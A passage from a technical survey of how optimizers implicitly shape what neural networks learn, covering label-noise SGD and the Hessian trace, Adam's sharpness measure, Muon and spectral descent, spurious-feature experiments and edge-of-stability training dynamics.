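$$\lambda=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B},\qquad R=-\frac1{2\eta}\,\mathrm{tr}\log\!\left(I-\frac\eta2\nabla^2L\right),$$

where $B$ is the batch size. As the learning rate goes to zero, $R$ approaches a quarter of the trace. At larger rates it penalizes the largest eigenvalues more heavily. With $\eta=0.01$, an eigenvalue of 10 contributes about 3% more than a quarter of its value, and an eigenvalue of 190, just below the stability threshold, about three times as much. Momentum of 0.9 makes $\lambda$ ten times as large. The theorem requires a smooth model and a start close to an exact fit, and a stationary point need not have the lowest possible $R$.

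Li, Wang and Arora described SGD's whole path along the set of exact fits over a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$, in the limit of small learning rate $\eta$. They assume that the exact fits form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank. Their result covers noise with any covariance, which determines the quantity that the drift reduces. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the parameters wander at random along the set, with a drift toward a smaller sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues. An exact fit with eigenvalues 100 and 1 has a larger trace than one with eigenvalues 20 and 20 but a smaller sum of logarithms, so this noise favors the first fit, whereas label noise, which favors a smaller trace, favors the second.

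With some kinds of noise, SGD does not consistently decrease any fixed quantity. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever. The result about the trace therefore depends on label noise, or other noise whose covariance is proportional to the Hessian, and does not automatically extend to the minibatch noise of ordinary training.

### Experiments with label noise

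Blanc and colleagues tested the theory by trying to recover a $100\times100$ matrix of rank five from 2,500 random linear measurements. They trained a factorization $UU^\top$ starting from the identity matrix, far from the tiny initial weights that low-rank bias usually requires. Training without label noise fitted the measurements but left the test error large. With label noise, the test error also went to zero, though much later than the training error. For random Gaussian measurements, the trace is on average proportional to the nuclear norm of $UU^\top$, which explains the recovery.

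Blanc and colleagues also fitted two-layer ReLU networks to 12 points on a plane. Without label noise, five random initializations gave five visibly different curves. With label noise, all ten initializations gave simple curves close to straight lines between neighboring points. A supporting theorem shows that a network can still lower the trace if its curve switches between bending upward and bending downward more often than the data require. They say this prediction about the function between the training points does not generalize in the most natural way to inputs with more than one dimension.

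Damian and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 from two deliberately poor starting points, both with 100% training accuracy. They reached the first by full-batch gradient descent, which gave 76% test accuracy. They reached the second by making the network memorize random labels before training it on the true ones, which gave 48%. They then ran SGD from each point with a batch size of 256, randomly flipping labels with probability 0.2. Test accuracy rose to the level of ordinary SGD from random weights in the first case and came within 1% of it in the second. The trace fell as accuracy rose, and larger learning rates had a stronger effect.

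These runs show that noisy training can move away from a bad fit, but they do not show that the trace caused the better accuracy, because other properties of the network changed too. Label flipping also changes where the loss is lowest. With two classes, the logistic loss and a flip probability of 0.2, the minimum is at a finite score of $\log4\approx1.39$, so the weights no longer need to grow without limit.

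### Adam lowers a different quantity

Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, extended the analysis to Adam and related optimizers. Under label noise, the squared gradient of parameter $j$ averages $\sigma^2H_{jj}$ near the zero-loss set, where $H_{jj}$ is the $j$-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. Adam divides by the root of this average, so the push from the noise is proportional to

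$$\sum_j\frac{\nabla H_{jj}}{\sqrt{H_{jj}}}=2\,\nabla\sum_j\sqrt{H_{jj}} .$$

When the stability constant $\epsilon$ is zero, Adam's drift can therefore stop only where the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries of $H$ is stationary along the set of zero-loss solutions. This sum is the trace of $\mathrm{Diag}(H)^{1/2}$, where $\mathrm{Diag}(H)$ keeps only the diagonal of $H$.

For the product $ab=1$ the sum is $|a|+|b|$, which is again smallest at $a=b=1$. For the regression example it is $2\sqrt{|w_1|}+4\sqrt{|w_2|}$ once one member of each pair has reached zero. This equals 4.47 at $(5,0)$ and 6.32 at $(0,5/2)$, and it peaks between them at 7.75, at $(5/3,5/3)$. Both ends are local minima, so Adam's endpoint can depend on where it starts even when SGD's does not.

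Square roots favor sparse solutions more strongly than absolute values do. Li, Wen and Lyu tested this on a model with 10,000 weights of the form $u_i^2-v_i^2$, 50 of them nonzero in the true solution, and inputs whose entries were all 1 or $-1$. They increased the number of training examples and ran each optimizer until its losses converged. Adam's test loss dropped abruptly toward zero at about 420 examples, while SGD's fell more gradually.

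They also varied the exponent in Adam's denominator, where zero gives SGD with momentum and one half gives Adam. Even small positive exponents produced the abrupt recovery, which suggests that the denominator causes it. But this result is a little surprising if the selected quantity is the whole explanation, because that quantity is almost the same for an exponent of 0.01 as for SGD.

Adam did worse than SGD when Li, Wen and Lyu trained two- and five-layer matrix factorizations on linear measurements of a low-rank matrix, with label noise. Its training error was similar, but its test error was higher. Adam ended with a smaller sum of square roots than SGD but a larger trace. In this problem a small trace roughly corresponds to a small nuclear norm, which suits a low-rank target. The sum of square roots depends on the coordinates used for the parameters and has no such connection to rank.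 Adam's bias therefore helps when the true solution is sparse in the model's own parameters, but can hurt when the solution has a different structure, such as low rank.

The proof assumes that $1-\beta_2$ shrinks in proportion to $\eta^2$, that $\beta_1$ is at most 0.9, and that the run stays near a smooth surface of exact fits. Its error bound shrinks only as $\eta^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so making the learning rate ten thousand times smaller reduces the bound by about a factor of ten. The analysis doesn't include weight decay, so it doesn't cover AdamW as people normally use it.

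### Finite-step corrections

Finite steps have an effect of their own, even without noise. Gradient flow follows a curved path, while one step of gradient descent goes straight. Over a time $\eta$, gradient flow moves the parameters by $-\eta g+\tfrac12\eta^2Hg$ to second order, where $g=\nabla L$, and gradient descent moves them by $-\eta g$. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that one can account for the difference by running gradient flow on a modified loss:

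$$\tilde L=L+\frac\eta4\,\|\nabla L\|^2 .$$

The gradient of the added term is the missing correction, $\tfrac12\eta Hg$. According to *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023), the remaining error after one step is of order $\eta^3$. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) restates the conditions as a sufficiently smooth loss and a sufficiently small learning rate.

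A quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$ shows what "sufficiently small" means. One gradient descent step multiplies the parameter by $1-\eta\lambda$. Over time $\eta$, gradient flow multiplies it by $e^{-\eta\lambda}$ and the modified flow by $e^{-\eta\lambda-\eta^2\lambda^2/2}$. For $\eta\lambda=0.1$, these factors are 0.900, 0.905 and 0.900. For $\eta\lambda=1.9$, the gradient descent factor is $-0.9$, but the modified flow gives 0.02. The modified flow's factor is always positive, so it cannot reproduce the oscillations at the edge of stability.

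The added penalty and its gradient are both zero at every exact fit, so the penalty can influence which exact fit gradient descent reaches but causes no drift afterwards. In the model $ab$, gradient descent without noise also multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2r^2$ at each step, but now $r$ goes to zero. From a start of $(2,0.1)$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the imbalance shrinks by about 1% in total before training stops. With a rate of 0.01, it shrinks by less than 0.1%.

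*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith et al., 2021) extends the method to SGD, where the penalty applies to the gradient of each batch. This penalty is also zero if the model fits every example. But on the dataset with two contradictory copies of each input, the average squared gradient at the best fit is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$, so the penalty has the same form as the one for label noise. The derivation assumes that the gradient is analytic near the current parameters, which is false where a ReLU unit switches on or off.

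*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2023) carries out the corresponding analysis for Adam, both for random batches and for the full training set. According to Li, Wen and Lyu, it shows that full-batch Adam at a constant learning rate is pushed toward sharper regions when $\beta_1<\beta_2$, as in the default settings. Their own finding that Adam reduces a form of sharpness covers a different stage of training, so the two results need not conflict. The correction derived by Cattaneo and colleagues describes the approach to the zero-loss set, and its error becomes hard to bound over the much longer period, about $1/\eta^2$ steps, in which the noise-driven drift takes place.

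## Experiments that change only the optimizer

Training the same architecture on the same data with two optimizers shows whether the optimizer affects predictions more directly than measuring margins, ranks or traces. Researchers can compare the two networks on inputs where the possible solutions disagree. Many such experiments use a spurious feature, which is part of the input that predicts the label in training but not where the model is later used. In a collection of bird photographs, for example, most waterbirds may appear in front of water. A network that recognizes the background and one that recognizes the bird can make nearly the same predictions in training, but they label a duck in a forest differently.

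Researchers often interpret the results in terms of simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple or strong features first and to rely on them. "Simple" can mean a straight decision boundary, a function of few inputs or a matrix of low rank, and an optimizer that favors one of these may not favor the others. The experiments also have to change the learning rate along with the optimizer, because a rate that suits gradient descent is usually far too large for Adam.

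### A straight boundary and a bent one

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues compared gradient descent and Adam on a task with two informative features in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025). In one version, the negative class is a single cluster around $(-0.375,0)$, and the positive class has two clusters, around $(0.225,0.3)$ and $(0.225,-0.3)$. Each cluster is a round Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best possible boundary bends around the negative cluster and lies close to $2x_1+|x_2|=0$.

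The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Training changes only their incoming weights, and each output weight stays fixed at $+1$ or $-1$. For the proofs, Vasudeva and colleagues used a linear loss and averaged the gradient over the whole data distribution. Under a linear loss, the derivative with respect to the network's output has the same magnitude for every example, however well the network already classifies it.

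A neuron with output weight $+1$ and incoming weights along $(0.98,0.2)$ is active on almost all of the upper positive cluster and about 95% of the lower one. These clusters pull it the same way horizontally but in opposite directions vertically, so the vertical pulls nearly cancel. By the formula for the average gradient, the remaining vertical pull is 4% of the horizontal pull. This is less than the 20% ratio between the neuron's own vertical and horizontal weights, so gradient descent turns the neuron toward the horizontal axis. In the end every neuron points along $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, and the boundary is the straight line $x_1=0$.

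Sign descent ignores the sizes of the pulls, so the small vertical pull moves the neuron as far as the large horizontal one, and the neuron approaches the direction $(1,1)$. Neurons with output weight $+1$ that start below the axis approach $(1,-1)$ instead. Those with output weight $-1$ alternate between stepping up and down as they move left, so they approach $(-1,0)$. In a very wide network, the resulting boundary is $3x_1+|x_2|=0$. This boundary and the best possible one both label the new input $(-0.1,0.4)$ positive, while the one from gradient descent labels it negative.

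The contrast between sign descent and gradient descent depends on how spread out the clusters are. If the clusters shrink to points, the vertical pulls on many neurons cancel exactly, and sign descent then moves those neurons horizontally too. Some other neurons are active on only one positive cluster and keep pointing at it even under gradient descent. For clusters in the positions above, about 30% of the neurons end up off the horizontal axis with sign descent and about 15% with gradient descent.

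In these proofs the clusters overlap and the linear loss has no minimum, so they do not concern a choice among exact fits. In an experiment closer to practice, Vasudeva and colleagues used Adam itself to train 1,000 neurons on 5,000 examples with the logistic loss. The boundaries had the same two shapes. At comparable training loss, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher, and 0.6 points higher when the clusters were closer together. These differences are small because few test points fall between the two boundaries, even though the boundaries look very different.

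### Tests with spurious features

The gaps were much larger when a correlation in the training data did not hold in the test data. In one task, the network had to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. In the training images, every zero had a small red patch in the corner and every other digit had a green one. The colors were swapped in the test images, so a network that used only the patch would get every one wrong. Vasudeva and colleagues measured simplicity by how often the network's predictions matched those of a linear classifier trained on the same task.

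Each image in the Dominoes dataset shows a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always determines the label, and the digit has a 95% correlation with the label. Vasudeva and colleagues divided the test images into four groups, one for each combination of digit and vehicle, and reported the lowest accuracy of any group. They repeated this with the digit blacked out. For a third measure, called decoded accuracy, they retrained only the last layer on data in which all four groups were equally common. This shows how much information about the vehicle the earlier layers contain, whether or not the original network used it.

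They also tested a three-layer network on strings of 50 bits. The core feature was a complicated function of eight bits that always matched the label. The spurious feature was a single other bit, which had a correlation of 0.9 with the label.

| Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Colored patch: accuracy with colors swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Colored patch: agreement with a linear classifier | 95.5% | 84% |
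| Dominoes: worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes: worst-group accuracy without the digit | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Dominoes: decoded worst-group accuracy | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Binary inputs: test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Binary inputs: decoded correlation with the core feature | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Binary inputs: decoded correlation with the spurious feature | 0.78 | 0.36 |

Adam did better on every measure, but its worst-group accuracy of 14.2% was far below the 50% expected from guessing. The Adam-trained network still classified most images in that group by the digit. The decoded accuracies were much higher, so both networks contained a good deal of information about the vehicle that their last layers did not use.

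Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, two of photographs and two of text. But Vasudeva and colleagues caution that simplicity bias can help when test data resemble the training data, and they do not recommend one optimizer for every purpose.

### Spectral descent and the order of learning

When gradient flow trains a two-layer linear network from small initial weights, the network learns strong directions before weak ones. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue that Muon does not keep this order, and that its solutions can generalize worse as a result. Their proofs are about spectral descent, a simplified version of Muon.

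Let $\theta$ be the strength that the network has learned in some direction and $\lambda$ the target strength. If the layers are balanced, each contributes $\sqrt\theta$. The gradient for either layer has size $\sqrt\theta\,|\lambda-\theta|$, which is larger for stronger targets. Spectral descent replaces this size with one and keeps only the sign, so each layer grows at a constant speed. In the time units of the earlier gradient-flow example,

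$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt\theta\;\mathrm{sign}(\lambda-\theta).$$

Therefore $\sqrt\theta$ rises at a rate of one half and reaches $\sqrt\lambda$ at $t=2(\sqrt\lambda-\sqrt{\theta_0})$. With $\theta_0=0.001$, this happens at $t=1.94$ for $\lambda=1$ and at $t=3.94$ for $\lambda=4$.

| Time | Learned strength, target 4 | Learned strength, target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
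| 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.35 | 1.00 |
| 3.94 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The two directions grow together until the weaker one reaches its final size, so spectral descent skips the nearly rank-one stage that gradient flow passed through. This can change the final solution when the data don't determine the whole matrix, as in matrix completion.

Dragutinović and colleagues also found a practical drawback of equal steps. Once a direction is almost learned, orthogonalization turns any small remaining error into a full-sized step, so the learned strength keeps oscillating around its target. Adding momentum did not stop the oscillation.

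### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the order of learning matters in a nonlinear network by adding one bright pixel to each MNIST image. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so either the handwriting or the pixel alone was enough to predict every training label. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD, Adam and Muon, in batches of 64, and tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

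At the default pixel intensity of 1, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit for much longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training, on images where the two features disagreed, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still followed the digit more often after 100 epochs of training instead of 10. It also reached a higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel than the networks trained with Muon or Adam.

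At higher pixel intensities, Muon instead did better than SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the features are learned. When the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger feature, and learning it first helps. SGD learns the pixel first when it is bright, while Muon learns some of both features. The reversal also appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel, though the differences then showed up on the images with conflicting features.

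This experiment separates two ideas of simplicity that coincide in the tests by Vasudeva and colleagues. A linear classifier can predict the label from the pixel's position, which has ten possible values, so the pixel is a much simpler feature than the handwriting. SGD's preference between the two changed with the pixel's intensity. If SGD always preferred features that a linear classifier can use, it should have relied on the pixel even when the pixel was faint. The strength of a feature therefore seems to matter more here than the complexity of the rule.

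The optimizers differed mainly in how much weight they gave each feature. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel perfectly, whether SGD or Muon had trained the network. But with binary inputs, Vasudeva and colleagues recovered much less of the core feature from the SGD network than from the Adam network.

Dragutinović and colleagues compared these results with curves from the linear theory. They assumed a strength for each feature and converted it into a share of the predictions. For example, strengths of 4 and 1 give shares of 80% and 20% once both features are well learned. The curves resembled the measured reliance on each feature for both optimizers. This supports the explanation, but it is not a forecast, because they did not calculate the strengths from the images.

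### One rule for many pairings

In a second task, both optimizers also fit the training data, but this time their predictions on the missing cases were completely different. The task has seven input domains and seven output domains, which stand in for sources such as text, images and sound. Each input domain encodes the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of four perpendicular vectors. The correct output for a number is the same vector in every output domain.

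The network has a separate linear encoder for each input domain, a separate linear decoder for each output domain and a shared $64\times64$ hidden layer. The training data pairs each input domain with only two output domains, the one with the same number and the next one, which covers 14 of the 49 possible pairings. SGD and spectral descent both reached a training loss of essentially zero, but only the SGD network also gave the right outputs for the other 35 pairings.

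The task is a form of matrix completion in which each known or missing entry is a whole block. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about four. With exactly four hidden directions, every input domain has to use all of them, so two output domains trained on the same input domain must decode these directions identically. Each output domain shares a training input domain with its neighbors around the circle, so all seven use the same rule, and the network produces correct outputs for the untrained pairings. The network trained by spectral descent had a much higher effective rank, so it could learn a separate solution for each pairing.

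Gradient descent finds the shared rule because a hidden component that serves many pairings receives gradients from all of them, so it grows faster than a component that serves only one. Saxe and colleagues had shown this faster growth in similar networks. Spectral descent orthogonalizes its updates, which removes this advantage. The components it ends up using then depend on other conditions, such as the random initial weights.

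Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small transformer with two attention layers of two heads each. The transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, $-1$ or $-3$. They then tested it on steps of $-2$. With SGD, the transformer handled these almost as well as steps of 2, but it did poorly with Muon, Adam and AdamW.

SGD's success was fragile, though. It too failed with the cross-entropy loss, with layer normalization, or with the feedforward layers found in standard transformers, and it struggled when each head had a lower rank. These changes bring the model closer to ordinary language models, so the experiment is weak evidence that SGD would find shared rules in those models.

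### Small batches and Muon's update

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, agree that full-batch spectral descent learns all directions together, but argue that the noise of small batches makes it learn them one after another again. When the gradient is a single number, spectral descent steps by its sign, so without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 produce equal steps. If random noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the gradient at each step, the sign is often wrong, and it averages about 0.08 for a gradient of 0.1 and 0.16 for a gradient of 0.2. The average step is then roughly proportional to the gradient.

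Jacobs and Burkholz applied this to the two-layer linear network. They assumed Gaussian noise, equally strong in all directions, with variance $\sigma^2\mathcal L$ for a loss of $\mathcal L$. The average of the sign is then

$$\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{sign}(\lambda-\theta+\xi)]=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\lambda-\theta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2\mathcal L}}\right)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2\mathcal L}}\;(\lambda-\theta).$$

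The error function $\mathrm{erf}$ is nearly a straight line close to zero, so the approximation holds when the noise is large compared with the gradient. Because the noise shrinks with the loss, it stays large by comparison throughout training. The factor in front is the same for every direction and affects only the speed of training. After a change of time scale,

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt\theta\,(\lambda-\theta).$$

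Stronger directions now grow faster, but this equation has a factor of $\sqrt\theta$ where gradient flow has $\theta$, which makes a substantial difference. The table shows how far a direction with a target of 1 has grown when a direction with a target of 4 reaches 90% of its final strength. Both start at 0.001.

| Dynamics | Progress of the weaker direction |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow, 2 layers | 1% |
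| Spectral descent with strong noise, 20 layers | 2% |
| Spectral descent with strong noise, 2 layers | 54% |
| Spectral descent without noise, 2 layers | 100% |

In the theory, the order therefore returns for two layers, but without the long delays of gradient flow. However, Jacobs and Burkholz saw clear delays when they trained a two-layer factorization of a $10\times10$ matrix with one example per batch. The delays remained when they added momentum or changed the learning rate. They suggest that real batch noise, which has low rank, separates the directions more strongly than the noise in their model.

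The noise can also change which exact fit training reaches. Jacobs and Burkholz proved this for linear regression in which each weight is a product of $L$ parameters and the update is sign descent, the counterpart of spectral descent for diagonal matrices. From a vanishingly small balanced start, the averaged path leads to the exact fit with the smallest $\sum_i|w_i|^{1+1/L}$. In the regression with $w_1+2w_2=5$, this gives a different prediction at $(2,-1)$ for each depth:

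| Method, from near zero | Endpoint $(w_1,w_2)$ | Prediction at $(2,-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sign descent without noise | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Sign descent with strong noise, $L=2$ | (0.56, 2.22) | −1.11 |
| Sign descent with strong noise, $L=20$ | (0.00, 2.50) | −2.50 |
| Gradient flow, $L=2$ | (0.00, 2.50) | −2.50 |

Jacobs and Burkholz tested the effect on a problem with 40 examples and 100 unknown weights, only five of them nonzero. At depth 20, full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss but spread the weight over many coordinates. Sign descent recovered the five true weights when each batch held one example or when they added noise to the full gradient. At depth 2, noise brought the solution closer to the true weights but did not recover them completely, as expected from the weaker bias toward sparsity.

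### Rank in vision and language models

Larger models have no target strengths to compare with a theory, so Jacobs and Burkholz measured the effective rank of these models' weight matrices, using the same entropy-based measure as Razin and Cohen. In a small Vision Transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, effective rank was lower with smaller batches at all three learning rates. As the batch size increased from 256 to 6,144 images, the effective rank of the matrix product that determines the attention weights rose by about 42%. Larger batches also tended to lower validation accuracy.

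The change was tiny in a language model with 162 million parameters, trained on 3.2 billion tokens of educational web text:

| Batch size | Total effective rank, fixed learning rate | Total effective rank, scaled learning rate | Validation accuracy, fixed rate | Validation accuracy, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 40.79% |
| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 | 40.48% | 40.71% |
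| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 | 40.18% | 40.78% |

Increasing the batch size fourfold raised the total by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate grew in proportion to the batch size. The differences exceed the variation between random seeds, but accuracy barely changed in the runs with the scaled learning rate.

Changing the batch size also changed the number of updates, as well as the noise. All the language runs used the same number of tokens, so a run with four times the batch size made a quarter as many updates. In similar experiments on CIFAR-10, each run lasted 300 epochs, and the runs with the largest batches made less than a hundredth as many updates as those with the smallest. Weight decay acts at every update, so small-batch runs had more of it too. An experiment that added noise to large batches while keeping the number of updates fixed would isolate the proposed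 cause, as the sparse regression test did. Jacobs and Burkholz did not test these models on spurious features, so it is unknown whether the lower rank changed which ones they relied on.

### Whether the results conflict

The digit-and-pixel task contradicts the broadest reading of *The Rich and the Simple*, that Adam makes networks less dependent on spurious features than SGD. The measurements are still compatible. In the tests where Adam did better, the spurious feature was easy for SGD to learn, and SGD lost its lead in the digit-and-pixel task when Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter.

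The studies also chose different moments at which to compare the optimizers:

| Test | Meaning of "simple" | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vasudeva and colleagues, clusters | Straight boundary | Comparable training loss |
| Vasudeva and colleagues, binary inputs | Function of fewer inputs | Lowest training loss that both optimizers reached |
| Dragutinović and colleagues, digit and pixel | Strongest feature first | Peak accuracy on digits without the pixel |
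| Dragutinović and colleagues, routing between domains | Low-rank hidden layer | Both training losses essentially zero |
| Jacobs and Burkholz, language model | Low effective rank of the weights | Same number of training tokens |

Peak accuracy is a generous standard because finding the peak requires test images without the spurious pixel, and anyone who had such images could train on them instead. Someone without them would probably use ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop, and that stays high whichever feature the network uses. The optimizers peak at different times, so another stopping rule might change the pixel intensity at which their ranking reverses. At pixel intensity 1, SGD's stronger reliance on the digit lasted to the end of training, so it does not depend on the stopping rule.

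Training loss matters for a similar reason, since a network that has made less progress may look simpler only because it has not yet learned the harder feature. Vasudeva and colleagues report comparable losses for the clusters and binary inputs, but they do not report this alongside the larger gaps on the colored patch and Dominoes. The routing task avoids the problem because both networks fit the training pairings perfectly. It is the clearest case in these studies of two optimizers reaching different exact fits.

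Tuning may also contribute to the differences between optimizers. For the digit-and-pixel task, Dragutinović and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each optimizer from a sweep. They also used weight decay of 0.1 on the matrices trained with Muon and mention none for SGD, so Muon's update may not be the only reason that training with Muon favored the pixel.

Jacobs and Burkholz would expect small batches to restore the order of learning, but Muon relied on the pixel with batches of 64, and spectral descent failed on the routing task with batches of 14. The gradient noise may have been too weak to restore the order. The routing task has only 56 distinct training examples, and every batch contained one from each pairing, so the gradient always reflected all the pairings. In the digit-and-pixel task, momentum of 0.95 averaged the gradient over roughly 20 batches before orthogonalization,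 which also reduces noise. Repeating both tasks with different batch sizes, down to a single example, would test this explanation.

### Predicting which optimizer will do better

Predicting the better optimizer before training requires knowing how strong each predictive feature is for the chosen network. In a two-layer linear network with standardized, uncorrelated inputs, these strengths are the singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, which one can calculate from the data. No such formula covers the convolutional network in the pixel experiment, where a feature's strength depends on the architecture as well as on the feature's brightness, frequency and correlation with the label. One could estimate the strengths by training the network on each feature separately and comparing how fast it learns, but none of the three studies tested whether such estimates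 predict the better optimizer.

Large initial weights also weaken the order of learning, even under gradient descent. For Muon, one would need to know how the batch noise compares with the gradient after momentum has averaged it. Whether weaker features have had time to grow depends on when training stops. If the training data omit some combinations, as in the routing task, one would also need to know whether a single shared rule covers them.

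Which optimizer does better depends on which features remain valid when the model is in use, as well as on what each optimizer learns. Learning the strongest feature first helps if that feature remains valid, but if it is spurious, an optimizer that learns weaker features at the same time has the better chance. When the features agree on every training example, the training set cannot show which of them will remain valid. In the digit-and-pixel images, the handwriting and the pixel both predict every label, so identifying the pixel as spurious requires knowing that later images will lack it.

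## Experiments on learning rate, sharpness and behavior on new inputs

Researchers can change the learning rate alone partway through a run and compare the result with an untouched copy, whereas replacing the optimizer changes many parts of the update at once. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) changed the learning rate when a network reached the edge of stability, where sharpness hovers near $2/\eta$. They wanted to know which training examples a network learns faster by staying there.

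### Leaving the edge of stability

Kwag and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units each to tell automobiles from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used full-batch gradient descent and squared error, with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the stability threshold at 200. When the sharpness first reached this value, they copied the network and continued training one copy at 0.01 and the other at 0.005. Halving the rate doubled the threshold to 400, so the second copy left the edge of stability until its sharpness had climbed to the new threshold.

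They repeated this with five random seeds and followed four groups of 50 training images. They compared the two copies at equal values of the learning rate times the number of steps, because the second copy trained more slowly.

| Group | Description | Learning rate at which the loss fell faster |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Images close to the average of their class | 0.005 |
| Boundary points | Images whose nearest neighbors come about equally from both classes | 0.005 |
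| Input-outliers | Typical images shifted far away from the other class | 0.01 |
| Output-outliers | Typical images with the wrong label | 0.01 |

Kwag and colleagues made the input-outliers by adding three times the difference between the two class averages to each image, or subtracting it. This gave some pixels values that no real image could have.

The averaged equations for the edge of stability help explain why some groups gain and others lose. Let $\ell_k$ be the average loss on group $k$, $L$ the loss on all the training data, $S$ the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ the average squared size of the oscillation. If time is measured as the learning rate times the number of steps, the loss on a group changes at a rate of

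$$\frac{d\ell_k}{d\tau}=-\langle\nabla\ell_k,\nabla L\rangle-\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\langle\nabla\ell_k,\nabla S\rangle .$$

At the moment of the split, the first term is the same for both copies. Only the copy at the edge has the second term, which comes from the push toward lower sharpness. This push lowers a group's loss if reducing the sharpness also reduces that group's loss. It slightly raises the loss on the training data as a whole, because the sharpness would otherwise rise as the loss fell. Staying at the edge therefore slows the overall decrease in the loss at first, and if the push lowers one group's loss, it raises the loss on other examples.

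The trade-off also appeared in a convolutional network and a residual network, with momentum, and with batches of 128 images. The groups that gained sometimes differed, and in the residual network the mislabeled images gained most.

These results are about how fast a network learns different examples. They do not show that the two copies end at different exact fits. When Kwag and colleagues halved the learning rate long after the sharpness had leveled off, the copies reached similar outcomes.

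### Which examples gain

According to Kwag and colleagues, a group gains from the edge of stability only if its gradient is aligned with the sharpest direction $v_1$ and stays large as training continues. They measured both conditions together with

$$(\nabla\ell_k\cdot v_1)^2=\|\nabla\ell_k\|^2\cos^2\theta_k ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the group's gradient and $v_1$. When the sharpness reached the threshold, $\cos^2\theta_k$ was close to 1 for the input-outliers and below 0.2 for the boundary points. In the copy that stayed at the edge, it then fell for the outliers, and the sharpest direction turned toward the boundary points. In the other copy, it stayed high for the outliers until the sharpness reached 400.

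The equation above contains the gradient of the sharpness, so alignment with $v_1$ is only a stand-in for the quantity in the theory. Kwag and colleagues also computed this gradient directly. The two measures of alignment had a rank correlation of 0.81 and gave the same leading group at 77% of the checkpoints, compared with 25% expected by chance.

To test whether alignment was necessary, they shifted each input-outlier by the same distance as before but in its own random direction. The gradients of the shifted images partly canceled each other, the group's influence on the sharpest direction fell about tenfold, and the group lost most of its advantage. Distance from the class average is therefore not enough unless the images also pull the weights in the same direction.

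To test whether a persistent gradient was necessary, they replaced squared error with cross-entropy, under which an example's gradient vanishes as the network becomes confident of the correct label. The input-outliers stayed aligned with the sharpest direction, but their gradients shrank and they lost their advantage. Only the mislabeled images still gained, because the network kept getting them wrong. This test is less clean than shifting the images, because changing the loss also changes the curvature and the rest of the training path.

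Kwag and colleagues then measured alignment for each of the 10,000 training images. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment was −0.11 while the sharpness was still rising and 0.39 at the edge of stability. This distance can be calculated before training, so it can be used to weakly predict which images will dominate the sharpest direction. The prediction holds only for a limited time, because the correlation later turned negative.

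The evidence about new inputs is more tentative. On the harder task of telling cats from dogs, the boundary points were farther from their class averages than the input-outliers, and they gained most from staying at the edge. When Kwag and colleagues increased the outliers' shift from three times the class difference to ten, the outliers gained instead. They then tested both versions on 50 ambiguous test images with tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors. The copy that had stayed at the edge was more accurate with the smaller shift, but the copy with the halved rate was more accurate with the larger one. On test images moved far in the outliers' direction, staying at the edge reduced the error only if training had used the larger shift.

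Each of these test results comes from a single seed. The underlying trade-off also weakened with more classes. On small ImageNet images with two or three classes, input-outliers benefited from training at the edge of stability, but with five or ten classes every group learned faster after training left the edge. With that many classes, several directions are close to being the sharpest, and no one group dominates.

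### Large learning rates and spurious features

Earlier work had connected large learning rates with the features a network learns. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) examined how large and small rates lead to different kinds of features. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) argued that large rates produce sparse representations, in which few hidden units respond to any one input.

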